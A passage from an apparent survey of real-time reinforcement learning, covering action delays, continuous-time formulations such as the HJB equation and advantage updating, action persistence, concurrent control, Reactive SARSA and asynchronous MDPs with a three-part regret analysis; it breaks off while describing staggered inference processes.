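Adding the pending actions to the state does not help here, because naming a color has no effect on the light. The augmented problem is an MDP, but with $q = 0.1$ and $d = 12$ its best policy scores 0.53 per step. No learning algorithm can beat that, however much experience it has, because the agent's last observation gives almost no information about the color that will be showing.

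The argument holds in the top row of the table, where nothing in the environment is random. There, an agent that knows the rules and its own pending actions can work out exactly which state its next action will take effect in. Even then, the agent does not control the first $d$ steps, because the environment has to apply something before the agent's first chosen action arrives. In cart-pole, the pole falls within about 10 steps if the opening actions are random, so at a delay of 15 or 25 steps the episode would be over before the agent's first decision took effect. Derman and colleagues avoided this by filling the opening queue with good actions from a controller they had trained without delay.

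### Learning with a pending action

Delay can also make learning harder, even where a good policy exists. Ramstedt and Pal studied this with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the force on a joint. An actor-critic method trains a policy, called the *actor*, together with a *critic*, which estimates values used to improve the actor. SAC also rewards the policy for staying somewhat random, which keeps it exploring. SAC is *off-policy*, meaning it learns from stored experience that earlier versions of the policy collected.

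SAC's critic estimates action values. In the real-time MDP, the value of picking $a'$ when $a$ is pending is

$$q(s, a, a') = r(s, a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a''}\bigl[\,q(s', a', a'')\,\bigr]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, here over the next state and the next choice. The new action $a'$ changes neither $r(s, a)$ nor the distribution of $s'$. It first affects the reward one step later, so learning what an action is worth takes two updates where one used to be enough. The algorithm also has to learn from data that the environment stores each choice and applies it later, although the designer knows that rule exactly.

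Ramstedt and Pal's *real-time actor-critic* (RTAC) builds the rule in by estimating the value of the pair instead:

$$v(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s, a)}\bigl[\,v(s', a')\,\bigr]$$

In a turn-based problem, off-policy methods usually cannot learn state values this way, because the stored next state resulted from the old policy's action and the algorithm cannot find out what a different action would have led to. In the real-time MDP, the stored $s'$ resulted from the pending action $a$, whatever the agent picked next. The algorithm can therefore replace the old choice with a fresh $a'$ from the current policy and still have a valid sample. Ramstedt and Pal prove that this critic gives the actor the same direction of improvement as SAC's critic would. Because it doesn't need the actor's current output as an input, one neural network can serve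 as both actor and critic.

"Real-Time Reinforcement Learning" compared RTAC with SAC on six control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with eight training runs per task. SAC did worse in the real-time versions of the tasks than in the ordinary ones. In real time, RTAC learned much faster than SAC and reached higher returns. In four of the six tasks, including the two hardest, Ant and Humanoid, RTAC with a one-step delay outperformed SAC with no delay.

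In those four tasks, a policy that acts one step late can earn more than SAC earned with no delay. This suggests that the delay did not force SAC's returns down, and that much of the drop probably came from the difficulty of learning. The comparison with undelayed SAC does not show that delay is harmless, because the two algorithms differ in more than their delay, and Ramstedt and Pal suspect that the merged network explains the advantage.

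The experiments also included two driving tasks in a simulator built on a game engine. The agent saw a single grayscale image and the car's speed, and it controlled the steering and a combined gas and brake pedal. It earned reward for speed along the road and lost reward for touching pedestrians or other cars. RTAC under the real-time constraint again beat SAC without it, over four runs per task.

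The new critic's contribution at a one-step delay is less clear than these results suggest. In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, Ramstedt and colleagues repeated the one-step MuJoCo comparison with a plainer RTAC that had separate networks and didn't normalize the critic's outputs. This version only slightly outperformed SAC, although the earlier study had also tried separate networks and kept much of the advantage. The pending action matters far more than either refinement. On their simplest task, SAC learned when its input included the pending action, but its results were nearly random without it.

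### Predicting the state the action will land in

An agent can use the queue to predict the state in which its action will take effect, instead of learning a policy for every combination of state and queue. Walsh, Nouri and colleagues prove in *Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback* that planning under constant delay is hard in general but tractable in several special cases, such as deterministic environments. Their algorithm, Model Based Simulation, estimates the undelayed MDP from experience, solves it, and then acts as if the most likely current state were the true one. It needs a finite set of states or a way to discretize a continuous state space.

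Derman and colleagues extend the idea to neural networks with an algorithm called Delayed-Q. It starts from the latest observation and applies a learned one-step model once for each pending action to predict a state. It then uses an ordinary Q-function to pick an action for that state. During training, it pairs each action with the state in which the action took effect, so the Q-function does not need to represent the delay.

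The evaluation compared Delayed-Q with Q-learning on the augmented state and with Q-learning that ignores the delay, using a maze, two balancing and swinging tasks, and eight Atari games. The delays were 0, 5, 15 and 25 steps. Delayed-Q had the best average return in 39 of 42 experiments. In the maze, the number of training episodes needed grew exponentially with the delay for augmented Q-learning but only linearly for Delayed-Q, and at a delay of 25 steps the augmented Q-table no longer fit in memory. In the noisy cart-pole task, Q-learning that ignored the delay failed badly at 5 steps, while augmented Q-learning performed moderately well up to 15 steps and then failed.

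The Atari results overstate how well Delayed-Q would work in a deployed agent. Learning to predict game images was still an open problem, so the method used the simulator itself to look ahead, which a deployed agent can't do. Even in cart-pole, where the model was learned, a perfect model could have raised the reward by 20 to 30%. In the Atari games, the three methods performed similarly at a delay of 5, but at 25 augmentation did no better than ignoring the delay.

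Neither the one-step model nor the Q-function depends on the length of the delay, so an agent trained at a delay of 10 steps also worked at delays from 5 to 15, and did better at the shorter ones. A policy over augmented states takes a fixed number of pending actions as input, so it is harder to use at other delays.

When the environment is random, an agent cannot predict its current state with certainty from a delayed observation, and a single predicted state can be seriously misleading. Derman and colleagues give the example of a position that drifts at random with momentum, so that once it is to the right of the start it tends to move further right, and likewise on the left. After a long delay it is almost certainly far from the start on one side or the other, but the average forecast puts it at the start. An agent relying on that forecast would wrongly choose an action that works near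 the start over one that works far from it. It can avoid this mistake by keeping a probability for each possible state, known as a belief.

*Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) looks for a smaller, abstract version of the augmented state, so that both the actor and the critic need less experience to learn. From a given cell in an open maze, for instance, the pending actions "left, then up" and "up, then left" lead to the same place and call for the same next move, so they can share one abstract state.

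Once delayed observations arrive, the training program can match each action to the state in which it took effect. *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (2026) trains the critic on these realigned records, while the actor sees only the delayed observations it will have when deployed. This improved learning compared with existing methods on a set of continuous control tasks. It makes a good policy easier to find, but the deployed actor still acts on old observations, so the limit in the light example remains.

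*Decoupled Delay Compensation* (2026) adds a layer to policies that a team of agents has already learned, without changing their training. The layer estimates the current state from late messages. This could suit a developer who has a good policy and discovers the delay only at deployment, but the accuracy of the estimate limits how well the policy can perform.

### When the delay varies

Real delays are rarely constant. Ramstedt and colleagues measured the delays between a computer and a flying robot connected by WiFi and found a spread of values, with outliers of up to a second. They extend the augmented state to

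$$\mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A}^K \times \mathbb{N}^2$$

which holds the latest observation, the last $K$ actions the agent sent, and two whole numbers for the current observation delay and action delay. $K$ is the largest total delay that the designer allows for. Recording the delays tells the agent how old its observation is and which of its actions have already taken effect. It also lets the model represent delays that depend on one another, as when a slow message is followed by a faster one that overtakes it.

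The maximum delay is partly a design choice. In the WiFi experiment, a step lasted 20 milliseconds, and a newer message almost always arrived before one delayed by more than 80 milliseconds. The program discards a late message if a newer one has already arrived, so a rare one-second delay does not require a queue of 50 actions.

Delay-Correcting Actor-Critic (DCAC) generalizes the idea behind RTAC. With a total delay of five steps, nothing the agent chooses now can affect its observations for several steps. DCAC can therefore take a stored stretch of experience of that length, replace the old choices in the queue with those the current policy would make, and treat the stretch as if that policy had generated it. This lets it learn from several steps of reward at once. With a constant total delay of three or five steps, DCAC clearly outperformed SAC, although both used the augmented state.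 With the WiFi delays, it also did best overall and was the only algorithm to escape from poor strategies on HalfCheetah, but none of the algorithms could learn Ant.

A simpler solution is to make every delay as long as the longest one. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) does this to run older algorithms on random delays. Whenever an action arrives, the system holds it until exactly $h$ steps after the agent chose it, where $h$ is the maximum delay. The delay is then constant, so the usual augmentation applies. But suppose that, in the light example with $q = 0.1$, a connection usually takes one step and occasionally takes 12. Delaying every action by 12 steps would lower the match rate from about 0.90 on most steps to 0.53 on all of them.

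Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, use a belief instead. According to a 2026 survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, their method updates the agent's belief as observations arrive, even out of order, and handles variable delays better than stacking recent observations.

All these methods assume that the hardware or the network imposes the delay. State augmentation becomes unwieldy when the agent chooses how long to think. *Finding the Time to Think* points out that the state would then have to grow with the number of available thinking budgets and record the progress of the current computation.

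## Continuous time: what happens when the time step shrinks

A five-step delay lasts half a second with 100-millisecond steps and five milliseconds with one-millisecond steps. The physical world has no steps, so the step length depends on a designer's choice or on hardware, such as a camera with a fixed frame rate. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) point out in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* that many standard test problems, including the MuJoCo tasks, only approximate continuous-time motion.

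Shorter time steps let the agent respond sooner. Doya (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning In Continuous Time and Space*, notes that coarse steps make control jerky, which is a problem in tasks such as driving a car, while fine steps require more memory and many more training trials. Doya instead formulated the learning problem without steps and left the choice of step to the numerical method that solves it.

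### Rewards per second

In continuous time, an equation gives the speed and direction in which the state is moving at every instant:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = F(s, a)$$

The reward becomes a rate $r(s, a)$, in units of reward per second, and the return adds it up over time:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-t/T}\, r(s_t, a_t)\, dt$$

The constant $T$ replaces the discount factor and sets how many seconds ahead rewards still carry much weight. If the agent receives a reward of 1 per second forever, the integral equals $T$, so the value is 10 when $T$ is 10 seconds.

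A program that approximates continuous time with steps of length $\delta$ should give a reward of $r\,\delta$ and discount by $e^{-\delta/T}$ at each step, where $r$ is the reward rate and $T$ is the discounting time constant. With $T = 10$ seconds and steps of 100 milliseconds, the discount factor is about 0.99, so the agent looks roughly 100 steps, or 10 seconds, ahead. If a programmer shortens the step to one millisecond but leaves the factor at 0.99, the agent still looks roughly 100 steps ahead, which is now only a tenth of a second.

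### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation

Suppose for now that nothing in the environment is random. The optimal Bellman equation for a step of length $\delta$ is

$$V(s) = \max_a \bigl[\, r(s,a)\,\delta + e^{-\delta/T}\, V(s') \,\bigr]$$

When $\delta$ is very small, two approximations hold. The discount $e^{-\delta/T}$ is close to $1 - \delta/T$. The state moves only by $F(s,a)\,\delta$, so the value changes by that movement times the slope of the value function, written $\nabla V$. Substituting both, and dropping terms that contain $\delta^2$, gives

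$$V(s) = \max_a \Bigl[\, r(s,a)\,\delta + V(s) + \nabla V(s) \cdot F(s,a)\,\delta - \frac{\delta}{T} V(s) \Bigr]$$

The terms with $V(s)$ alone do not depend on the action, so they can move outside the maximum. Subtracting $V(s)$ from both sides and dividing by $\delta$ leaves

$$\frac{1}{T} V(s) = \max_a \bigl[\, r(s,a) + \nabla V(s) \cdot F(s,a) \,\bigr]$$

This is the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation*, or HJB equation, which Doya derives in the same way. The left side is the value lost to discounting per second. On the right, $r(s,a)$ is the agent's current reward per second, and $\nabla V(s) \cdot F(s,a)$ is the rate at which the value rises as the state changes. Under the best action, these two gains exactly offset the loss from discounting.

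Suppose a robot that drives at one meter per second is five meters from its charging dock. It gets no reward on the way and a reward of 1 per second once it arrives. With $T = 10$, the dock has a value of 10, and a place $d$ meters away has a value of $10\,e^{-d/10}$, or about 6.07 at five meters. The left side of the equation is therefore 0.607. Driving towards the dock raises the value by 0.607 per second, so the two sides match. Standing still gives 0 on the right, and driving away gives −0.607.

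If random noise disturbs the state, the equation gains a term for the curvature of the value function. At a sharp peak in value, for instance, a push in any direction leads to a lower-value state, so noise lowers the value there even if it averages to zero. Doya's simulations omitted this term, although the policies included random exploration. The simulations still worked well, possibly because the noise was small.

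The HJB equation also shows how to choose an action. In many mechanical systems, acceleration is proportional to force. If the designer also picks a suitable cost for using force, a formula gives the best force from the slope of $V$, with no search over actions. Doya tried this on a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so it must swing back and forth to gain momentum. This method learned the task in fewer trials than a continuous actor-critic method.

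That actor-critic method needed about a fifth as many trials as an older discrete one. However, both used the same time step of 0.02 seconds, and Doya attributes the difference to better generalization between neighboring states. A computer still has to use a finite time step, which reduces Doya's learning rule to a standard discrete one.

### Why Q-learning stops working

The HJB equation contains the state value $V$ but no action value $Q$. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that the equation compares actions through a rate instead. Q-learning depends on $Q$, so it has no direct counterpart in continuous time. Baird noticed this in the early 1990s, and Tallec and colleagues later proved it under smoothness assumptions.

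The action value with step $\delta$ is the reward for one step plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$Q_\delta(s,a) = r(s,a)\,\delta + e^{-\delta/T}\, V_\delta(s')$$

As $\delta$ shrinks, the first term goes to zero, the discount goes to 1 and the next state $s'$ approaches $s$, whichever action the agent took. So

$$Q_\delta(s,a) = V_\delta(s) + O(\delta)$$

where $O(\delta)$ stands for a difference that shrinks at least in proportion to the step. In the limit, every action in a given state has the same value.

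At its dock, the robot earns a reward of 1 per second and the value is about 10. Suppose it wrongly switches the charger off for one step, then switches it back on.

| Length of step | Cost of one wrong step | Share of the value | Cost divided by step length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.1 | 1% | 1 per second |
| 10 ms | 0.01 | 0.1% | 1 per second |
| 1 ms | 0.001 | 0.01% | 1 per second |

An exact table of action values would still rank the two actions correctly at one millisecond. But a neural network only estimates those values, and its errors don't shrink with the step. An error of 0.01 is harmless when the values differ by 0.1, but it hides a difference of 0.001. The difficulty arises because Q-learning evaluates each action by the effect of a single step, even though leaving the charger off for a whole second still lowers the total reward by about 1.

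### Learning the advantage as a rate

The last column of the table stays the same at every step length, which suggests learning that quantity instead. Baird's *advantage updating* does this. It learns the state value together with a rescaled *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's own choice, per second:

$$A_\delta(s,a) = \frac{Q_\delta(s,a) - V_\delta(s)}{\delta}$$

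Tallec and colleagues prove that this quantity has a limit as the step shrinks and that the limit still contains the information needed to improve a policy. Doya relates it to the HJB equation. The optimal advantage is the expression inside that equation's maximum minus $V(s)/T$, so it is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. For the robot five meters from the dock, it is 0 for driving towards the dock, −0.607 for standing still and −1.21 for driving away.

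Baird had tested the idea only on a simple problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Tallec and colleagues extended it to neural networks with *Deep Advantage Updating*. One network estimates $V$ and another estimates $A$, and training fits $V + \delta A$ to the usual Bellman target. The algorithm also subtracts the second network's output for the best action, so that the best action's advantage is always zero. Without that constraint, at a time step of one millisecond, an error of 0.01 in $V$ could go undetected because an opposite error of 10 in every advantage would cancel it in the sum.

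Besides rescaling the advantage, exploration and the learning rate also have to change. A common way to explore is to take a random action on a small fraction of steps. At a thousand steps per second these random actions average out, and the robot moves almost as if it were not exploring. Tallec and colleagues instead add noise that drifts slowly in physical time, so that a deviation lasts long enough to have an effect. The learning rate has to shrink in proportion to the time step. If it shrinks faster, in the limit the parameters stay at their initial values, and if it shrinks more slowly, they can grow without bound in an arbitrarily short time.

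The experiments compared Deep Advantage Updating with DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, on five control tasks at several step lengths, with five training runs each. Deep Advantage Updating did reasonably well at every step length on Pendulum, Bipedal Walker and Ant. With shorter steps, DDPG performed worse on Ant and Half-Cheetah and became more erratic on Pendulum. The results on Cartpole were too noisy to interpret.

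On Half-Cheetah, the new algorithm was also sensitive to step length. Tallec and colleagues suspect that the value function there lacks the smoothness their proofs require, because the simulated animal can settle into moving on its head or its back. Their replay memory also held a fixed number of steps, so it covered less physical time when the steps were shorter.

### When the environment is noisy

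A separate line of work starts from stochastic control, the mathematics of steering systems under continuous random disturbance. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (Nguyen, 2026) traces it to a 2020 formulation by Wang, Zariphopoulou and Zhou, in which the action sets the average direction of movement and can also affect the size of the random disturbances. In 2023, Jia and Zhou built on this formulation with a continuous-time version of Q-learning. Their function $q(s,a)$ is the rate at which the return changes if the agent briefly takes action $a$ and then goes back to its policy. This is the same rescaled advantage, extended to noisy environments.

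Noise creates a second problem, even for an algorithm that learns only state values. Standard methods compare the value of a state with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and train the network to minimize the squared difference. Over a short time $u$, the predictable part of the difference is proportional to $u$, but the random part is proportional to $\sqrt{u}$. Suppose both have size 1 over one second. Over one millisecond, the predictable part is 0.001 and the random part is typically about 0.03, so after squaring, the random part is about a thousand times larger. The network can reduce the squared difference by flattening the value function, which makes it less sensitive to noise but not more accurate.

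Jia and Zhou avoid the squared error by using a *martingale*, a random process whose expected future value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the estimates of $V$ and $q$ are right, the discounted value plus the rewards so far, minus the accumulated $q$, forms a martingale. Their algorithm adjusts the estimates until they pass a series of tests for this property. Nguyen objects that the choice of tests is largely heuristic and that the method combines $V$ and $q$ in one optimization problem that is hard to train. In Nguyen's experiments, earlier continuous-time methods did worse than discrete ones even when the time between decisions varied, which should have favored the continuous-time methods.

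Nguyen's alternative trains the two functions in turn. With $V$ fixed, the program estimates $q$ from short stretches of experience, and averaging over many samples removes most of the noise. It cannot then set $V$ to the largest action value, as Q-learning does, because over a tiny interval that is almost the old $V$. Instead it moves $V$ a small distance in the direction that $q$ indicates. In the simplest version, the update is

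$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\, \max_a q(s,a)$$

where $\eta$ (eta) is a step size for the algorithm and has nothing to do with the time step of the environment. The updates stop when the largest $q$ is zero in every state, which is the HJB equation.

Nguyen built this into a continuous-time version of SAC and compared it with four discrete algorithms and with earlier continuous-time ones, using 12 training runs per task. It outperformed both groups on control tasks with irregular decision times. In a trading task, it made a 21% profit over one quarter, nearly twice that of the next best method. One quarter is too short to show much about a trading strategy, and the comparisons come from Nguyen's own preprint.

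### Choosing how long to hold an action

Most practical systems keep a discrete time step, and designers have to choose its length. *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Mazzolini et al., 2020) studies this as a choice of *action persistence*, the number $k$ of base steps for which the agent repeats each action. With $k = 10$ and a base step of 10 milliseconds, the agent makes a new decision every 100 milliseconds.

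Like any coarser time step, persistence can lower but never raise the reward of the best possible policy. Metelli and colleagues bound this loss, and the bound depends on how quickly the environment responds to actions. A ship would lose little if its rudder moved only once a second, but a small drone could crash if its motors adjusted that rarely. But longer actions have larger effects, which are easier to learn from limited data. They also reduce the number of decisions between an action and its eventual reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 per short step, the agent looks about 100 decisions ahead. If each action lasts 10 steps ($k = 10$), the factor becomes $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$ and the agent looks only about 10 decisions ahead. The best persistence therefore depends on both the task and the learning algorithm.

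Finding the best persistence doesn't require a new experiment for each candidate. In the Bellman equation for persistence $k$, the agent chooses an action once and then repeats it for $k - 1$ short steps. The algorithm by Metelli and colleagues can apply these steps one at a time to data collected at the base time step. It estimates a value function for each candidate $k$ and then uses a heuristic to pick the one whose policy should do best.

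A single fixed persistence may suit some states and not others. A self-driving car, for example, can go longer between control updates on an empty road than near an intersection. *TempoRL* (Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) lets the agent choose how long to hold each action. The agent uses one Q-function to pick the action and a second, which depends on the state and that action, to pick the number of steps. A seven-step hold also contains every shorter hold within it, so it gives the agent 28 examples to learn from.

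They tested this in small grid worlds with a maximum hold of seven steps. In one with a cliff, TempoRL was 12.4 times faster than Q-learning at learning to reach the goal reliably. Much of this advantage depended on how the agents explored. In that test, both began by acting entirely at random and became less random over 10,000 episodes. When they took random actions 10% of the time throughout, both scored 0.99 for learning speed on a scale up to 1, although TempoRL still needed about 5 decisions per episode, compared with 17 for Q-learning.

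Holding an action also means ignoring new observations until the hold ends. This is safe in a grid world where nothing else moves, but it could be dangerous on a busy road. Robots that execute a chunk of several planned actions have a similar limitation.

### Reacting instantly still assumes free computing

In the HJB equation, the best action at time $t$ depends on the state at time $t$ and takes effect at time $t$, so the turn-taking assumption remains even without time steps. It also remains when actions are persistent, because the agent still chooses each action instantly before holding it.

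Shortening the steps does not remove the delay either. If a network takes 20 milliseconds to compute an action, the robot reacts 20 milliseconds late whether each step lasts 100 milliseconds or one. With one-millisecond steps, however, the augmented state has to hold 20 pending actions.

Doya's formula for the best force helps here because it replaces a search over actions with a quick calculation. Engineers can also use faster hardware or smaller controllers, or bring the robot to rest before each observation. Xiao, Jang and colleagues (2020) list these measures in *Thinking While Moving*, but instead include the computing time in the continuous-time problem. They call this *concurrent control*, as opposed to *blocking control*, in which the robot finishes one action before it observes and chooses the next.

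Let $H$ be the time between observations and $t_{AS}$ the time the robot needs to capture the state, run the policy and send the result. At time $t$, the robot observes the state and starts computing its next action, $a_i$. Meanwhile it continues with the previous action, $a_{i-1}$. At time $t + t_{AS}$ it switches to $a_i$, even if the old action has not finished. The action value is then the average of

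$$\int_t^{t+t_{AS}} \gamma^{t'-t}\, r(s_{t'}, a_{i-1})\,dt' \;+\; \int_{t+t_{AS}}^{t+H} \gamma^{t'-t}\, r(s_{t'}, a_i)\,dt' \;+\; \gamma^H\, V(s_{t+H})$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount per second. The first term is the reward during the computation, which the new action can't influence. The second is the reward from the new action until the next observation, and the third is the value of everything after that.

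If computing takes no time, the first term disappears and the formula reduces to the ordinary one, in which the agent reacts instantly. If it takes the whole interval, the second term disappears and the new action has no effect before the next observation, as in Ramstedt and Pal's formulation. The formula does not cover a policy that takes longer than $H$ to compute an action.

Xiao and colleagues prove that the matching Bellman update is a contraction, so each application shrinks the error in the estimates by at least a fixed factor. Q-learning converges because of this property. Their method needs only a small change to an existing algorithm, which is to give the Q-function the previous action and the computing time as extra inputs, much as the augmented state in a fixed-delay problem includes the pending actions. According to VentureBeat's *Google's AI enables robots to make decisions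 on the fly* (2020), the method can also use a feature called *vector-to-go*, which describes the action that the robot is still due to execute when it measures the state.

In the main experiments, a robot arm grasped objects. He (2020) reports in *Google Brain's DRL Helps Robots 'Think While Moving'* that the concurrent policy was 31.3% faster than a blocking one in a large simulation. On a real arm picking objects from a bin, it was 49% faster, moved more smoothly and grasped about as successfully. Objects in a bin mostly stay where they are, so the result shows that a robot can cope with its own motion while it computes. Xiao and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of catching a ball, which would also require the policy to predict how something else moves.

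Concurrent control can make learning harder. *PI-QT-Opt* (2022), a study of robots that learn many tasks, used concurrent control in its real-world evaluations for faster and more reactive motion. When it trained models on a blocking version of its object-moving tasks, they learned faster and performed better in the end. A concurrent policy also has to learn where the arm will be by the time its action starts.

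## Asynchronous interaction: environment, inference and learning at separate speeds

Concurrent control lets a robot keep moving while it chooses an action, but it does not account for the time the robot spends learning. It also fails when a large network takes many environment steps to make one decision. Asynchronous interaction lets the environment, inference and learning each run at its own speed.

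### Acting before learning

One remedy changes only the order of the steps in the program. SARSA, a relative of Q-learning, takes its name from the five things that each update uses: state, action, reward, next state and next action. After taking action $A$ in state $S$, the agent observes the reward $R$ and the next state $S'$ and chooses its next action $A'$. It then updates its estimate with a learning rate $\alpha$:

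$$Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \alpha\,\bigl[R + \gamma\, Q(S',A') - Q(S,A)\bigr]$$

A standard SARSA agent chooses its next action $A'$, updates its value estimates, and then carries out $A'$. *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* proposes Reactive SARSA, which carries out $A'$ immediately and then updates. The update cannot change $A'$ in either version, so in a turn-taking environment both versions take the same actions and learn the same policy.

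The order of acting and learning matters in an environment that keeps moving. Suppose an agent travels up a corridor at constant speed, can sense only whether there is a wall on its left, and has to turn left at an opening. If choosing an action and learning each take time $t_c$, the SARSA agent overshoots the opening by the distance it covers in $2t_c$, and the reactive agent overshoots by half as much. The reactive agent still cannot notice anything that happens while it is learning.

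Travnik and colleagues measured the effect on one joint of a robot arm. The arm rotated at constant speed until, at a random moment, the state changed from "normal" to "emergency". The agent did not know which state was the emergency and had to learn to stop there. To imitate slower learning, they added delays of 50 to 500 milliseconds to each update, and they ran 30 trials of 20 episodes each. Longer updates hurt both the reactive agent and standard SARSA, but they hurt standard SARSA more and made its results more variable. The reactive agent's median reaction time was about half the added delay, probably because the emergency began, on average, halfway through an update. Standard SARSA has to wait for another full update before it acts. By this reasoning, with a 500-millisecond update, the reactive agent would react in about 250 milliseconds and standard SARSA in about 750.

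In the egg experiment, four people pressed the stop button, and each algorithm controlled 80 episodes with a learning delay of 50 milliseconds. Reactive SARSA failed to stop in time about as often as a hard-wired stopping program, and standard SARSA failed more than four times as often. The experiment was small and the delay was simulated, but the effect was large and had a clear mechanism.

Reactive SARSA needs no extra hardware, so it suits a small computer that can do only one thing at a time. It shortens the reaction time but not the full cycle, because the agent must still finish inference and learning before choosing another action. Riemer and colleagues point out that Ramstedt and Pal's one-step formulation has the same limit. Both use one process for inference, so an agent with a large network acts rarely.

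### Default actions and three separate times

To describe an agent that acts rarely, a model has to specify what happens on the steps in between. An *asynchronous MDP* adds a rule for this to the usual states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards:

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r, \beta \rangle$$

The new element $\beta$ (beta) is the *default behavior*, a policy that supplies an action whenever the agent has none ready. Its actions need not be ones the agent could choose. For example, a drone's default might be a built-in stabilizer that the agent does not control directly. When no chosen action is available, the environment moves according to

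$$p^\beta(s' \mid s) = \sum_{a} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\beta(a \mid s)$$

Riemer and colleagues then distinguish the environment step time $\tau_{\mathcal{M}}$, the inference time $\tau_\theta$ and the *interaction time* $\tau_{\mathcal{I}}$, the time between two successive actions that the agent chooses. All three can vary from step to step, and a bar, as in $\bar\tau_\theta$, marks an average.

Inference time and interaction time are easy to confuse because they are equal when an agent computes one action at a time. They differ when several computations overlap. Similarly, a bakery with four ovens started 10 minutes apart can take out a loaf every 10 minutes, even though each loaf bakes for 40 minutes.

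These times and the asynchronous MDP together define a *delayed semi-MDP*, in which the agent makes a decision every $\lceil \tau_{\mathcal{I}}/\tau_{\mathcal{M}} \rceil$ steps and each action takes effect $\lceil \tau_\theta/\tau_{\mathcal{M}} \rceil$ steps after the observation it is based on. The default behavior applies on any step without a chosen action.

The model addresses Travnik and colleagues' objection to ordinary semi-MDPs because it includes the inference time and specifies what the environment does during it. The proof that the result is still a semi-MDP follows the one that Sutton, Precup and Singh gave for options. Because the underlying process is Markov and the default behavior is fixed, each state and action determines an expected reward and a joint distribution of the next state and the elapsed time, as a semi-MDP requires. The agent can improve an option's policy or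 stop the option early, but it has no control over the default behavior.

### Three sources of regret

*Regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. In this case, the comparison is with an ideal policy that acts on every environment step without delay. Riemer and colleagues prove that the regret accumulated over $\tau$ seconds is the sum of three terms:

$$\Delta_{\text{realtime}}(\tau) = \Delta_{\text{learn}}(\tau) + \Delta_{\text{inaction}}(\tau) + \Delta_{\text{delay}}(\tau)$$

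They also work out how fast each term grows in a worst-case environment. The notation $\Omega(x)$ means "at least in proportion to $x$", and $\Theta(x)$ means "in proportion to $x$".

Learning regret is what the agent loses by exploring and by not yet knowing the environment. Turn-based agents have it too. It grows as

$$\Delta_{\text{learn}}(\tau) \in \Omega\!\left(\sqrt{\tau/\bar\tau_{\mathcal{I}}}\right)$$

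where $\tau/\bar\tau_{\mathcal{I}}$ is the number of actions the agent has taken. Known algorithms come close to this bound. After 100 times as many actions, the total loss is only about 10 times larger, so the average loss per action fades.

Inaction regret comes from steps on which the default behavior acts in the agent's place:

$$\Delta_{\text{inaction}}(\tau) \in \Theta\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\bar\tau_{\mathcal{I}}} \cdot \frac{\bar\tau_{\mathcal{I}} - \bar\tau_{\mathcal{M}}}{\bar\tau_{\mathcal{M}}}\right)$$

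This is the number of steps without a chosen action. The proof uses an environment with a good state that gives a reward of 1 and a bad state that gives 0. Any action the agent chooses leads to the good state and the default always leads to the bad one, so the agent loses one point of reward for every step it misses.

Delay regret is what the agent loses because its actions respond to old observations:

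$$\Delta_{\text{delay}}(\tau) \in \Omega\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\bar\tau_{\mathcal{I}}} \cdot \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,1 - p_{\text{minimax}}^{\lceil \tau_\theta/\tau_{\mathcal{M}} \rceil}\bigr]\right)$$

The number $p_{\text{minimax}}$ measures how predictable the environment is at its least predictable point. Each state and action has a most likely next state, and $p_{\text{minimax}}$ is the lowest probability of that next state across all states and actions. In a deterministic environment $p_{\text{minimax}}$ is 1, so this bound is zero however slow the model is.

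The worst-case environment here resembles the switching light, but has many states arranged in a ring. On each step, it stays in its current state with probability $p$ or moves to the next one. The agent scores a point for naming the current state. An agent that acts $k$ steps late and names the last state it saw is right with probability $p^k$. Unlike the light, a very large ring almost never returns to an old state, so the score can fall towards zero.

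Since $p_{\text{minimax}}$ counts every change of state, it can overstate how hard an environment is. A tighter version in the proof treats states as the same if they share an optimal action. Random changes then count only if they call for a different action, so random movement in the background of a game is ignored.

### Why one process never catches up

When a single process computes one action after another, the interaction time equals the inference time. Dividing the inaction regret by the elapsed time then gives a constant loss per second:

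$$\frac{\bar\tau_\theta - \bar\tau_{\mathcal{M}}}{\bar\tau_{\mathcal{M}}\,\bar\tau_\theta} = \frac{1}{\bar\tau_{\mathcal{M}}} - \frac{1}{\bar\tau_\theta}$$

The right-hand side is environment steps per second minus actions per second. At the Game Boy's 59.73 frames per second, a model with an inference time of 200 milliseconds chooses 5 actions per second, so about 55 frames a second get no chosen action. Each inference lasts 11.95 frames, which rounds up to 12, so one frame in 12 gets a chosen action and the other 11 get the default.

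Unlike learning regret, the loss from missed frames doesn't shrink with experience, because training a model doesn't make it run faster.

How much harm this does depends on the default action. Doing nothing for 11 frames only wastes time in Pokémon Blue, but in Tetris the agent can miss the chance to place a piece. The formula assumes that the default is always a bad choice.

### Staggering the computations

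The remedy that Riemer and colleagues propose is to run several inference processes at once and start them at different times. The offset is essential. If 12 processes started together and took equally long, they would all finish together, and 11 of the 12 actions would be overwritten. Their main algorithm keeps the processes evenly spaced even though it does not know the inference time in advance. Each process repeats this loop:

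1. It sleeps for any pause that other processes have assigned to it, then reads the current state.
2. It computes an action and records how long that took.
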